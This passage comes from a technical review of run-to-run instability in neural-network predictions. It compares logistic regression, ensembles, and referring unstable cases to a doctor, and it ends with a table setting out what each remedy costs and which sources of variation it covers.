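Whether to replace the network with a simpler model depends on how much accuracy the network adds. In Lopez-Martinez and colleagues' study, logistic regression had almost the same AUC as the network for heart-failure admissions and a much steadier ranking, so the simpler model looks like the better choice there. For diabetes, the network's AUC was much higher, so averaging several networks would make more sense than switching to logistic regression. A simple model's predictions can also change with the training data, since logistic regression's risk estimates varied widely when Miller and Blume redrew a small training set.

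### Referring the cases that change

A hospital can also accept the variation and have a doctor review the patients whose predictions change between runs. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test molecules by how often their predictions flipped between ten runs. The top 30% accounted for 58% to 100% of all flips, depending on the task. Because the ranking and the flips came from the same runs, these figures show how concentrated the flips are, not how well they can be predicted. With only one extra run to build the ranking, the top 30% covered 48% to 83% of the flips, compared with an expected 30% for a random selection of the same size.

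A single model's uncertainty takes less compute to measure than disagreement between runs, but it is a worse guide to which predictions will flip. The tenth of cases with the highest uncertainty contained 21% to 47% of the flips, while the tenth with the most disagreement contained 25% to 60%.

One extra run misses many unstable patients, however, because two runs usually agree even about a patient whom one run in ten would classify differently. Black, Leino and Fredrikson proposed a stricter rule in 2022, in which an ensemble answers only if a statistical test supports its majority, and otherwise abstains. If the test checks whether the two answers could be equally common among all possible runs, at the usual 5% level, ten models would have to split at least 9 to 1. Five models would be too few even if they all agreed, because five coin flips all land the same way about 6% of the time.

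Referral depends on how well the people who receive the cases judge them, and it sends some groups of patients to a doctor more often than others. In the chemistry data, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable on the three most unbalanced tasks. In medicine the rarer class is usually the people who have the disease, so more of them would go to a doctor, which may be what a hospital wants. But referral doesn't help a patient whom every run gets wrong, because the runs agree.

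### What each remedy costs and covers

The costs in the table are multiples of one ordinary training run and one ordinary prediction.

| Remedy | Training | Each prediction | Effect on variation from the seed | Effect on variation from new data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of $N$ networks, same data | $N$× | $N$× | Divides it by about $\sqrt{N}$ | Removes only the seed's share | Cost |
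| Snapshot ensemble of five | 1× | 5× | Like two or three separate networks | Probably little | Did nothing on handwritten digits |
| Test-time augmentation | 1× | 2× to 162× | Up to the effect of two networks | Probably little | Weak on ImageNet |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 1× | Cuts disagreement by 20% to 40% | Some, if the penalty is strong | More agreement on wrong answers |
| Confidence penalty alone | 1× | 1× | Very little | Unclear | Worse calibration |
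| Imitating the previous model | 1× | 1× | Keeps the new model near the old one, but not near other new ones | Same | Carries old errors forward |
| Smoother activation function | 1× | 1× | Large if runs share starting weights and rough data order | Unclear | Little help with heavy shuffling |
| Bagging with $N$ networks | $N$× | $N$× | Reduces it | Reduces it, probably less for truly new cases | Cost |
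| Twin-bootstrap | 2× | 2× | Reduces it | Reduces it, with the same caveat | Can destroy accuracy if the penalty is too strong |
| Logistic regression, fitted to convergence | Under 1× | Under 1× | Removes it | Smaller than for a network, but still large | May be less accurate |
| Referral when runs disagree | 2× or more | 2× or more, plus a doctor's time | Flags it | Flags it if the runs use different samples | Misses errors that all runs share |
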